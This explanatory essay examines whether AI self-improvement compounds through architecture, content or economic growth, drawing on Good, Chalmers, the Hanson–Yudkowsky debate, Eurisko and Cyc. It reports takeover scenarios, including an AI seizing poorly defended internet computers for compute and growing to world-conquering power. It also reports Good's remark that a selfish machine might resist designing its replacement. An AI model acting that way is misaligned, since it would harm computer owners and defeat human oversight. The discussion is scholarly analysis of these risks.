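# Recursive self-improvement: do AI gains compound through cognitive architecture, accumulated content or economic growth?

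## What recursive self-improvement is and what is in dispute

Recursive self-improvement happens when artificial intelligence helps build better artificial intelligence. The better system then helps build its successor, so one gain may lead to another. AI companies already use their models this way, and few people doubt that it helps. People disagree about whether the gains compound, meaning that each round makes the next one larger or quicker, and about what would make them compound. The answer affects how much warning people would get before AI far exceeded human ability.

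### Good's argument and its missing step

The statistician I. J. Good sketched the idea before the technology existed. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then build one with the intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine." Science would then advance explosively, by which he meant far faster than ever before. He guessed this would happen in 1978.

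The most widely quoted version came a few years later. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, though most later writers date it to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion.'"

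"Unquestionably" is too strong, because the premises show that the first machine can design a better second one, but not that the step from the second to the third will be as large or come as soon. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) rebuilt the argument premise by premise and identified its most crucial assumption as a "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He noted that the thesis could fail if a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If that halving continued forever, the machines would keep improving but never get more than about 21% past where they started.

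The research time, computing power and money that an improvement takes matter as much as its size, and researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Suppose a new machine is 10% better at research than its predecessor. If the next improvement takes 5% more work than the last, the machine finds it a little sooner and the loop speeds up. If it takes 30% more work, the wait is about 18% longer, and a loop that continues like this slows down even though every machine is better than the one before. An explosion requires each improvement to make the next one easy enough to find. Good considered cost in 1962, when he asked for a more economical machine, but the famous passage leaves it out.

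### Forms of self-improvement

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term recursive self-improvement very broadly. It applies whether humans still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, and whether the gains fizzle out or explode. This usage is sensible because it leaves the disputed question open.

In the most literal form of recursive self-improvement, an AI rewrites its own files. More often, an AI helps people build a separate successor by writing code, running experiments or producing training data. Good had already distinguished between a machine improving itself and designing a successor. He wrote that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so people could let it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

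AI can also improve the algorithms used to build AI. Ord's examples include better optimization algorithms for training neural networks, from 2016, and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, from 2022. Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplication, so a more efficient method can reduce the computation needed for many of them. AI can help with hardware too. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that AI already aids chip design and could one day run the robots that make the chips.

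These forms differ greatly in speed. A software improvement can be used in further research almost immediately, as Chan and colleagues point out, while a hardware improvement usually requires years of manufacturing and construction first. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to complete one loop.

### Automation and acceleration

According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some leading AI companies apply the phrase to any contribution by AI to better models, and others only to AI that improves models fully autonomously. Two people who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid this ambiguity by defining four narrower terms.

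A feedback loop exists when a system's outputs later become its inputs. Almost every technology has one. For example, better chips run better chip-design software, which helps engineers design better chips. "R&D automatability" (R&D is research and development) means that AI can, on its own, improve technology at least as much as human researchers can at the same cost. A company could reach that point and still employ researchers, because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly. "Self-sustaining acceleration" means that AI is enough to keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in inputs from outside the loop, such as human labor or computing power for training. "Intelligence explosion" is used here only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.

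Research that can be automated won't necessarily accelerate, though Good's "unquestionably" assumes that it will. In a laboratory where machines do all the research, progress would still slow if discoveries got harder faster than the machines got better. Acceleration can also happen before full automation, since the definition holds human labor constant and doesn't require it to be zero.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capabilities to become literally infinite. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" more loosely, for an AI-driven speedup that compresses years of advances into months or less. Most of the argument is about this looser sense. A software intelligence explosion is one in which better algorithms drive the speedup while the amount of computing hardware stays fixed.

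### Three shapes of growth

A quantity grows linearly if it increases by the same amount every year. It grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor every year, and faster than exponentially if that factor keeps rising. All three quantities in this table start at 2.

| Year | Linear (adds 2) | Exponential (doubles) | Faster than exponential (squares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
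| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 256 |
| 4 | 10 | 32 | 65,536 |

After one year the columns are identical, which is one reason that a short record of AI progress says little about its shape.

Some growth equations go further and reach infinity by a definite date, a feature known as a finite-time singularity. Chalmers quotes an early example from 1996 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and AIs then take over the design work. Once their own speed has doubled, they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. Counting the first two years, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Yudkowsky later dropped the estimate, and infinite speed is physically impossible. Such a model can still be a good description of the years before it breaks down.

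Ord shows that very fast growth need not have such a date. The squaring column grows faster than any exponential, yet it is finite in every year. A true singularity requires the generation time to shrink toward zero. If each trip around the loop takes three months, no gain per trip, however large, will produce a singularity.

### Elasticity and diminishing returns

The shape of AI progress depends on how strongly the parts of the loop respond to one another. Economists measure this with elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If 1% more researchers produce 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5. Doubling the researchers then yields only about 41% more discoveries, which is an example of diminishing returns. Returns diminish in research partly because people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts, and partly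 because ideas get harder to find once the easy ones are gone.

For AI, the most important output in these models is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of capability. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues give, algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

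Their core feedback loop has two links. Higher efficiency makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further efficiency gains faster. The loop's strength is the product of the two links' elasticities. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% more efficiency raises capability by 0.8% and 1% more capability speeds up discovery by 0.5%. The strength is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Past discoveries also affect the pace of new ones directly, by helping researchers or by leaving them only the hard problems. If this second effect has an elasticity of 0.5, the total is 0.9.

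If the total is below 1, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises, and progress fizzles. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and above 1 it accelerates in a self-sustaining way. Raising the second link from 0.5 to 0.8, with everything else unchanged, brings the total to 1.14, so progress accelerates instead of fizzling. Modest disagreements about measurement can therefore lead to very different forecasts. The elasticities can also change along the way, so an acceleration may not last.

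When AI does all the research, a simpler number captures much of this and quantifies the step missing from Good's argument. That number is the returns to research, r, which is how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose the chips are fixed, so that doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers running at once. If r is 1, doubling cumulative effort doubles the workforce. The next doubling of effort takes twice as much work, but the workforce is also twice as large, so it takes the same time as before and growth is exponential. If r is 2, the workforce quadruples and the next doubling of effort takes half as long. If r is one half, the workforce grows by only 41%, the next doubling of effort takes 41% longer, and progress slows.

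### The warning of September 2026

Philosophers and people on internet forums used to be the main ones discussing this question, but by late 2026 AI companies were discussing it too. In July, staff at the major Western AI laboratories, including some chief scientists, signed a statement that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprinted in full. The statement says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress.

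A more detailed warning, a paper by Chan and colleagues, followed on September 28. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reported in Axios that the people behind it included Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist and Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Chan and colleagues observe that AI now writes most of the code inside the companies that build it, and they expect it to take over most of the remaining research work within a few years. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one developer's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands. In one of their scenarios, a year of progress takes about five weeks.

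The authors are less certain than the headlines. They list four frictions that could hold the loop back:

- diminishing returns to research
- limits on data and on experimental compute, the computing power that researchers use for trial runs
- tasks that resist automation
- steps that simply take time, such as training runs that can last three months or more

They call the evidence that AI could overcome these frictions preliminary and sometimes mixed. Several of the authors work for the companies in question, so they have both a close view and a stake. Still, their warning is hard to dismiss as outsiders' speculation, because they are trying to build the technology themselves.

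### Four answers to "what compounds?"

The oldest part of the dispute depends on a distinction between architecture and content. Architecture is the set of general algorithms by which a mind learns and reasons, and content is the knowledge, skills, data, modules and tools it can draw on. A new pharmacist who learns quickly has an advantage in architecture, while a colleague who has spent twenty years learning which drugs interact has an advantage in content.

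In a language model, architecture includes the transformer, the network design behind most current models, and the procedure that adjusts the network during training. Content includes the training text, the facts and skills the model absorbs from it, and any search engine or calculator the model can use. The two can be hard to separate. When a model learns from practice problems to check its own steps, the skill it gains is content but works rather like a better way of thinking.

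Yudkowsky thinks AI gains compound through cognitive architecture. Human knowledge has built on itself for thousands of years, while the brain that produces it has stayed much the same. An AI could rewrite its equivalent of the brain, then use the improved version to do the next rewrite. He expects this to make takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, very fast. A takeoff that is both very fast and local, meaning confined to one AI or project, is called "foom."

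The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the question with Yudkowsky in 2008, argues that AI gains compound through accumulated content. In his view, ability comes mostly from many useful pieces that build up over time rather than from a master algorithm. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he applies this idea even to insects, attributing their intelligence largely to doing many small things robustly in complicated environments.

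A third answer is that AI gains compound through economic growth. More capable AI raises economic output, and the extra output pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable again. The pace of this loop depends on how quickly factories, power plants and investors' budgets can grow.

The newest answer is automated AI research. AI systems do the work of researchers, and their discoveries make AI more capable and more efficient, so the same chips can run more and better AI researchers. This loop can continue without new factories, though it may still run short of computing power for experiments.

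More than one of these loops can run at once. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strengths of separate loops add up, so someone can believe in one without denying the others. The dispute is over which loop is strong enough to raise the total above 1, and which input runs out first.

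## The case that gains compound through cognitive architecture

In November and December 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about takeoff in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, many of the comments, and a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011.

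Hanson began by imagining UberTool, a company that improves a set of tools, uses the better tools to improve them again, and keeps the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s developed the computer mouse, hypertext and other tools, partly to get better at developing tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and never dominated any industry. Hanson asked why anyone should expect more from a self-improving AI.

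Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools helped people type and edit their ideas, but couldn't improve the brain processes that did the hard part of invention. Suppose Engelbart expected a word processor to make people 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing was struggling with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2%. Engelbart's team also got most of its technology from the outside world. If a team creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up the total by 0.5%. Yudkowsky wrote that things would have been different if each mouse click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

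### Five levels of improvement

To show what the mouse failed to reach, Yudkowsky sorted the causes behind any solved problem into five levels.

| Level | What belongs to it | Human example |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | The process that builds the mind | Natural selection |
| Cognitive | The mind's basic algorithms | The circuitry of the visual cortex |
| Metaknowledge | Knowledge about how to discover things | The scientific method |
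| Knowledge | Facts and theories about the world | How gravity works |
| Object | Particular problems | Designing a bridge |

Architecture corresponds roughly to the cognitive level, and content to the two levels below it. A change at a higher level affects everything below it, but nearly all human inventions have been at the lower levels. None of them, from farming to science, rewired the brain, so Yudkowsky calls the cognitive level "protected". Evolution has likewise produced cats and butterflies without changing how natural selection operates, apart from a few events such as the origin of sex, which let selection combine genes from two parents.

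Human programmers initially work at an AI's metacognitive level. If they ask a sufficiently advanced AI for a chess program, it writes one and its own mind stays the same. If they ask for a better way to store and retrieve memories, the AI does much the same kind of work, but it also stores memories, so it can install the new method in itself. When it does, its object-level output rewrites its cognitive level, and the AI takes over part of the programmers' job. It then uses its improved mind on the next task, which may be to improve that mind again. Yudkowsky reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for this case, a much narrower usage than Ord's.

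Hanson asked why only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive, since many inventions widen the range of things people can usefully change and so help produce further inventions. He also tested the ranking of levels against history. If changes near the top matter most, they should coincide with the biggest increases in growth. But he estimated that the arrival of humans, farming and industry raised growth rates by similar amounts, although only the first involved a new kind of brain. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and their writing did little to improve farming.

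Yudkowsky answered that population and output are poor measures of how fast designs improve. If wolves come to hunt 20% better but burn 10% more energy, the land may support fewer of them, because prey is limited. This defense is reasonable, but it also weakens his case because, as Hanson pointed out, if past changes near the top did not cause the visible speedups, history offers little reason to expect a speedup from the next one. Hanson added that being able to rewrite one's own mind does not bring the wisdom to rewrite it well.

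### What sets the speed of a search

Yudkowsky treats invention as a search through a huge space of possible designs, nearly all of them useless. The speed of the search depends on three things. "Optimization slope" is the number and quality of improvements within reach. "Optimization resources" are the computing power, sensory data and trials available for finding them. "Optimization efficiency" is how well the searcher uses those resources, which depends on the design of its mind and what it knows. For a chemist looking for a better battery, the slope is how many promising compounds resemble the ones already tested, the resources are the laboratory and its budget, and the efficiency is the chemist's skill at choosing what to test.

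An improvement in architecture raises efficiency, which speeds up every later search. But Yudkowsky did not expect smooth progress, because the slope, resources and efficiency of the search can each change abruptly. The slope can steepen or flatten as the search enters a new part of the solution space. Efficiency can jump with a single insight, as when calculus made a whole range of physics problems easier. He expected an especially large jump once an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite the textbooks.

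An AI's computing power can also jump. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that needs fifty years to carry out the improvements it already has in mind, and then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet or rents more. He guessed that ten thousand times the computing power might make a moderately efficient AI run only ten times faster. That would cut the fifty years to five, and every later improvement to the code would run on all the new hardware.

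### From a curve to a feedback loop

Reinvestment can change the shape of growth as well as its speed. Yudkowsky uses an example about bonds to explain what he expects when an AI's gains feed back into the process that produces them. Someone with $100,000 in bonds at 5% interest who spends the interest receives $5,000 a year indefinitely. If they reinvest 80% of the interest, the holdings grow by 4% a year and are worth about $711,000 after fifty years.

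He expresses the change in two equations. Without feedback, the total achieved so far, y, depends only on elapsed time, so y = f(t). With feedback, the speed of progress depends on the total through the same function, so dy/dt = f(y). For example, steady growth, y = mt, becomes dy/dt = my. The solution is exponential growth, y = Ce^(mt), where C is the starting amount.

If growth was exponential to begin with, replacing y = e^t with dy/dt = e^y gives y = −ln(C − t), which reaches infinity at the finite time C. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a new version of his 1996 calculation, in which chip engineers run as software on the chips they design. He called the scenario unrealistic.

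One can also test whether a feedback loop is strong by changing its output and seeing how its speed changes. Yudkowsky guessed that giving Intel's human engineers computers from ten years earlier or later would change an eighteen-month doubling time by about a month. If the engineers themselves ran on the chips, hardware six doublings ahead would make their research 64 times faster. Hanson noted that the chip expert Jed Harris seemed to disagree with Yudkowsky's guess about Intel.

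Hanson's main objection was that the equations include only two factors, which speed each other up, and omit everything else, including diminishing returns. In real economies, dozens of factors develop together, many of them in feedback loops, and the combined result is usually exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. A foom would require one loop to be much stronger than all the effects that dampen it.

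Yudkowsky agreed that nobody could solve such equations for a real AI, and he offered only qualitative predictions. But he thought past trends were no better a guide, because they come from a world without this loop. He had also claimed that economists mostly treat discoveries as arriving from outside their models, but he withdrew this after Hanson and another commenter pointed him to the literature on endogenous growth, which studies where innovations come from.

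Each of them identified a real weakness in the other's method. The equations describe what a strong self-improvement loop would do, but they don't show that an AI would have one. The old trends can't be used to measure the strength of such a loop because none existed at the time.

### Why the loop should flatline or explode

Yudkowsky illustrated the threshold between failure and explosion with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on December 2, 1942. A uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one split atom that go on to split another. If k is 0.9994, each generation of neutrons is slightly smaller than the last and the reaction dies out. Fermi's team crossed the threshold by pulling a control rod out another twelve inches, and k reached 1.0006. After 10,000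 generations, a reactor with a k of 0.9994 would have about a quarter of 1% of its original number of neutrons, while one with a k of 1.0006 would have about 400 times the original number.

Yudkowsky (2013) also argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the time each round of improvement takes matters as well as the gain per round. Fermi's pile doubled its output only every two minutes because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that were delayed. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that can rewrite its code or rent more servers could compound its gains faster than one that must wait for new chip factories.

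He cautioned that the comparison is only an illustration. Uranium atoms keep splitting in the same way, whereas an AI has to find a new improvement each time, so its k can change from one round to the next.

A self-optimizing compiler falls below the threshold. A compiler translates code that people write into code that a machine runs, and an optimizing compiler also makes the program faster. If it compiles its own source code, the result is a faster compiler that makes the same improvements as before, so compiling the source code again changes nothing.

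Yudkowsky considered an optimizing compiler that normally runs out of time before finding every improvement. Suppose it makes itself 20% faster. It can now search 20% further in the same time, which raises the total gain to 24% if gains are proportional to search. The next round raises it to 24.8%, and the total never exceeds 25%. Each gain is only a fifth as large as the one before, so k is 0.2. The compiler doesn't understand what its own program is for, so it cannot invent a better way to optimize. Eurisko, a 1980s program that could rewrite its own rules, got further before it also stopped improving.

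Yudkowsky expected a young AI to flatline in the same way if left alone. Programmers would have to push it forward until its improvements were large enough to set off others, and after that he expected an explosion. He thought progress could continue at a human pace only if diminishing returns offset the AI's gains almost exactly, through every jump in hardware and insight, which he compared to flying through a very narrow keyhole. According to a summary by the other participant in *3rd discussion*, he later accepted that deep learning had produced powerful capabilities without recursive self-improvement.

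He also named two outcomes that should not happen if he was right. In one, an AI improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stops. In the other, an AI barely modifies itself, programmers push it to human level and somewhat beyond, and it keeps improving smoothly without an intelligence explosion. He thought smooth progress up to average human ability was possible but unlikely, and said it would count somewhat against his view.

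The range of outcomes between flatline and explosion is wider than the nuclear comparison suggests. Suppose self-improvement has diminishing returns, so that progress follows dy/dt = √y. Starting from almost nothing, y grows roughly as the square of elapsed time. It never levels off or explodes, and each doubling takes longer than the one before. Many other patterns of diminishing returns behave similarly. Although steady exponential growth requires an exact balance, growth with lengthening doubling times doesn't, and it could pass through human levels at a moderate pace. To rule this out, Yudkowsky needs evidence that the returns to designing better minds do not diminish much, and he looked for it in human evolution.

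### The argument from chimpanzees

Humans and chimpanzees separated a few million years ago and, by Yudkowsky's figure, share 95% of their DNA. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning, is about six times as large. The two species differ far more in what they can do than in these measures. Natural selection has no foresight, and Yudkowsky thinks its pressure was roughly constant, yet it produced this difference in ability without vastly more time, genes or brain tissue.

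Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. The later step should have taken much longer if better minds became drastically harder to design, so Yudkowsky concludes that returns did not diminish noticeably on the way to human intelligence. An AI that understood its own design should do better than evolution, which searches blindly.

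He attributes most of the gain in intelligence to better wiring. Four chimpanzees have about as much brain as one human, but they cannot do one human's work. *New report*, his announcement of the 2013 paper, treats the growth of hominid brains as a sign that extra tissue was becoming more useful, presumably because the wiring had improved. On this reading, brain size does not directly measure how much intelligence extra tissue adds.

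Chess programs show a similar difference between hardware and algorithms. Yudkowsky observes that each time a fixed program's computing power is multiplied by the same factor, its rating rises by only a constant number of points. Better programs raised ratings far more. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, had a rating of around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second. The later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with about a fifth of that computing power. With a 500-point advantage, a player should score about 95% of the available points. Human programmers made those improvements, so the comparison shows that algorithms matter, but not that a machine can keep finding better ones.

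Yudkowsky acknowledged a measurement problem in the evolutionary evidence. Steps that took equal time show constant returns only if they were equally large, and nobody has a scale for the intelligence of extinct species. People may have picked out *Homo erectus* because it lived long enough ago to have its own name, not because it marks a particular amount of progress. Yudkowsky was also unsure whether a few final changes had produced a sudden leap or a long series of changes had added up to one. He described the evidence for a built-in threshold as only a light suggestion.

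Even if the evolutionary argument works, it only covers progress up to human intelligence. To argue that progress could continue past that point, Yudkowsky relied on the flaws in human thinking. Scientists chase false leads and cling to silly ideas, and human neurons fire far more slowly than computer chips run. He estimated that removing the wasted effort alone would speed up the thinking behind key scientific insights at least a thousandfold.

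Hanson replied that noticing a car's bumper is too heavy does not teach anyone to build a car. He accepted that evolution had probably left substantial improvements to find, but that does not show how quickly anyone could find many of them, or how much they would matter compared with accumulated content. A computer automatically avoids some human flaws, such as getting tired or having to eat. Fixing others, such as clinging to silly ideas, may require the kind of insight whose difficulty is in dispute.

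Shared culture is another possible explanation of human success. Hanson observed that useful brain changes could not spread from early humans to chimpanzees, because genes could not cross the species boundary, while innovations among humans spread by imitation and communication. The human advantage over chimpanzees may therefore be weak evidence of how far one AI could get ahead of others that can copy it. Yudkowsky's own account partly supports the cultural explanation. He holds that human cognition has stayed roughly constant for the last ten thousand years. People went from hunting and gathering to building computers in that time, so accumulated knowledge must explain that part of the human advantage.

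He replied that culture depends on the right kind of brain. Chimpanzees take no part in human science, because explaining an idea to one would take more effort than its contribution could ever justify. Similarly, a human could not simply install an AI's improved algorithms. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks culture alone could have produced human progress. But a brain change that first made cumulative culture possible could have had enormous effects only once, and AI systems that learn from human writing already have access to that culture. Further improvements in architecture might bring smaller gains.

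### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky restated the question in economic terms. An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, each of which increases its ability to think. The open question is how much thinking it gains for the thinking it puts in. He described three possibilities, using k from the nuclear example.

| Outcome | Value of k | What happens |
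|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | Below 1 | Better minds are rarely worth their cost, and life goes on much as before |
| Combustion | Slightly above 1 | AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, perhaps until it doubles every month to every year |
| Explosion | Far above 1, with a short generation time | One AI quickly and vastly improves itself |

The argument that self-improvement will fizzle out is that many problems require exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. If so, an AI that invests w units of work gains only log(w). With natural logarithms, investing 1,000 units returns about 6.908. Adding that return to the original investment raises the next return to about 6.915, and further rounds change almost nothing. Yudkowsky attributed the combustion view roughly to Hanson and argued for the explosion view himself.

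He thought history supported no single law of returns. Intel spent exponentially more on research and got chips that improved exponentially. The number of scientific papers has also grown exponentially, but he doubted that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than in the forty years before. He warned against picking whichever example fit one's favorite forecast. A good model would explain all of these cases by how hard each kind of improvement is to find and how capable the people or machines looking for it are.

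This was also Yudkowsky's answer to people who simply extend old trends. He argued that physics would allow thinking a million times faster than the human brain's. At that speed, a year of thought takes about 31 seconds, and he asked whether researchers who thought that fast would still need eighteen months to design the next generation of chips. They probably would not, although building and testing the chips could take them nearly as long as before. The example shows that faster thinking would break the old trend, but it provides no evidence that each improvement in architecture leads to a larger one. Yudkowsky had said in 2008 that considering only faster researchers misses the interesting part of the problem.

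The paper leaves open how large the returns are. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down the curves it assumes and say which past observations would prove those curves wrong.

### How fast Yudkowsky expected it to be

On December 1, 2008, Yudkowsky defined a "fast" takeoff as one that takes "weeks or hours rather than years or decades." By the end, the AI would be far smarter than anything else and could quickly develop technologies that would take humans decades, probably including molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom).

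Nine days later, Hanson summarized the claim as growth from unimportance to world-conquering power within roughly a week. He guessed that this meant growth by a factor of more than 10^20. Yudkowsky said that this did not sound right for a week, except perhaps at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology. In his own sketch, people spent "some number of years" pushing the AI up to the critical point. The AI would then improve by a factor of 10^2 to 10^6 to reach nanotechnology, and grow further after that. The two may have had different measures in mind. Hanson was counting total capacity to do things, something like economic output, and he assumed that an AI able to take over the world would need about as much of it as all of humanity has.

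On December 11, Yudkowsky wrote that his core argument did not require a takeoff in one week and would still hold for one that took two years. He still thought a takeoff would probably be fast by human standards if it happened at all. A computer core running at two billion cycles per second performs about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century. He considered this range narrow and thought a process running at computer speed would be unlikely to fall within it just because that pace suits humans. But the count leaves out waiting, such as the months a training run can take.

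Hanson pointed out that if a two-year foom became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secret for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of."

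## The case that gains compound through accumulated content

Secrecy helps an AI project only if the project can keep improving without the rest of the world, and Hanson doubts that it could. He thinks that minds improve mainly by gathering many small parts, and that no single team makes more than a small share of them.

Summing up his side of the 2008 debate in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson separated content from architecture by how modular a feature is, meaning how easily someone can add or replace it without redesigning everything around it. A table of drug interactions is modular, so it counts as content, while a method of storing every memory counts as architecture because the whole mind depends on it. Hanson agrees that content builds on itself, since someone who knows more can learn faster, but he expects this to happen across a whole community of AI developers rather than inside one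 machine.

### Tools that improve tools

Hanson opened the debate with a general account of how tools improve each other. One type of tool aids another if people use the first to improve the second. Steam engines drained coal mines, coal fueled ironworks, and iron went into better steam engines, so the aid ran in a circle. When such a circle is short and its links are strong, all the tools in it can improve quickly together, which Hanson calls a storm of mutual improvement. Most storms soon end, and he counts no more than three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

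The founders of UberTool, Hanson's imaginary company, believe they have found the next one. They ask a venture capitalist for millions of dollars and expect to sell only a few minor patents until they are ready to take over. Hanson asked what would convince the investor that the founders had even a tiny chance.

Hanson uses Engelbart's career as evidence that key insights aren't enough. In 1962 Engelbart published a plan for using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. Six years later he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a working system that included email and video conferencing. He had understood computers, the most powerful invention of his century, earlier than almost anyone, and he had a skilled team working on the same loop that UberTool's founders describe. Yet the tools don't seem to have made his team radically more productive, even at improving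 its tools.

Hanson doubts that traveling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software would have made much difference to Engelbart. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and a large community of builders and users usually accumulates the small ones. Anyone who sees a modern word processor can copy the idea of an undo command, but only long use shows which actions people want to undo and in what order.

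Yudkowsky blamed the failure on the brain, which the mouse left unchanged. Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that modern computers made an office worker only 10% more productive than the tools of 1950 did, even at building better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that only the part of the gain that goes into making still better tools counts, and he wasn't sure that computer science would be far behind without the mouse. Even if a 50% gain in the team's productivity led to a further 10% and then 1%, the team would end up only about 67% more productive, too little to compete with an outside world with a thousand times as many brains.

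Engelbart led a human team with early insight into self-improving tools, but it failed to get far ahead of others. Both men would have predicted that, so the failure can't settle their dispute.

### Minds and cities

In his 2010 post *Is The City-ularity Near*, Hanson extended the argument from tools to minds. He cites figures that put the land around New York City at $5.5 trillion in 2002, more than a quarter of the value of all land in developed countries. People pay so much because of the other people there and how the city brings them together. Yet nobody understands in any depth why the city's organization works so well, and much of it dates from the age of horses and typewriters.

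Hanson then imagines geniuses who discover a deep mathematical theory of cities. They design a perfect city, earn trillions from its land, use the money to develop better theories, and eventually build a war machine and enslave everyone. He argues that nobody worries about this because nobody believes a flash of insight could reveal such a theory. A city works because people have gotten many interdependent details right. Moving a train station changes which shops survive, which changes where people want to live. A planner who redesigned everything at once would have to know in advance which changes were good. Hanson thinks minds are like this too, so they improve best gradually.

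The comparison is a good reason to doubt that anyone will design a superhuman mind from scratch, but it is a poorer guide to how fast gradual improvement could be. Programmers can quickly copy an AI, change one part, watch the results and delete the copy, which is roughly what planners would need to do with New York and can't. Testing a change on a large model takes a lot of computing power, but if each trial is quick, many small changes can add up in a short time. An AI that gets better at programming can also help with its own next redesign, which a city can't do.

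### Eurisko

Both men drew evidence from Eurisko, the 1980s program that rewrote its own rules and then stalled. Its creator, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, had earlier written AM, which searched for new mathematical ideas. AM relied on heuristics, rules of thumb for guessing which ideas are worth exploring. It began well and then ran out of interesting things to find. In *EURISKO*, Lenat blamed this on AM's inability to discover powerful new heuristics.

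Some of Eurisko's heuristics proposed new heuristics, and they could apply to any rule in the program, including themselves. For example, it started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. Most of the conceptual work went into finding a way to write the rules so that changes would be useful rather than break them. Lenat applied the program to chip design and to the war game Traveller, where it designed space fleets and became champion without having played a human before.

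Yudkowsky thought Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, but its improvements didn't lead to enough new ones. Lenat helped prune its heuristics, but eventually he couldn't get it to improve any further.

Yudkowsky concluded that Eurisko lacked insight, by which he meant the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the useless options in a search. Lenat concluded that it knew too little about the world. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, the software developer Stephen Wolfram (2023) describes Lenat's belief that Eurisko should be able to reason as people do if it had the kind of knowledge they have. Both Yudkowsky and Lenat therefore thought Eurisko lacked knowledge, but they disagreed about whether a program needs a few general principles or a vast number of particular facts.

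### Cyc

In 1984 Lenat set out to supply the facts with a new project, Cyc, which employed people to write down common sense by hand in a logical language that a computer could reason with. Common sense here means what an encyclopedia assumes its readers already know, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. Lenat saw Cyc as a "knowledge pump," according to *Obituary for Cyc* (2025). Once people had primed it, it would learn by reading ordinary texts and running its own scientific experiments. In *When Will Machines Learn*, he called the lack of such a knowledge base the major bottleneck to machines acquiring knowledge automatically.

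Lenat and Ramanathan Guha wrote in 1993 that researchers could make only limited progress by adjusting a program's architecture, and that sooner or later someone would have to "bite the Content bullet." They changed Cyc's design only when new content required it.

Hanson found this theory plausible. He told Yudkowsky that anyone who admired Eurisko so much should take seriously the lesson its creator, Lenat, drew from it. He accepted that Cyc still held too small a fraction of common sense to give much reason to expect human-level AI soon. But he expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowing a lot mattered nearly as much as Lenat believed.

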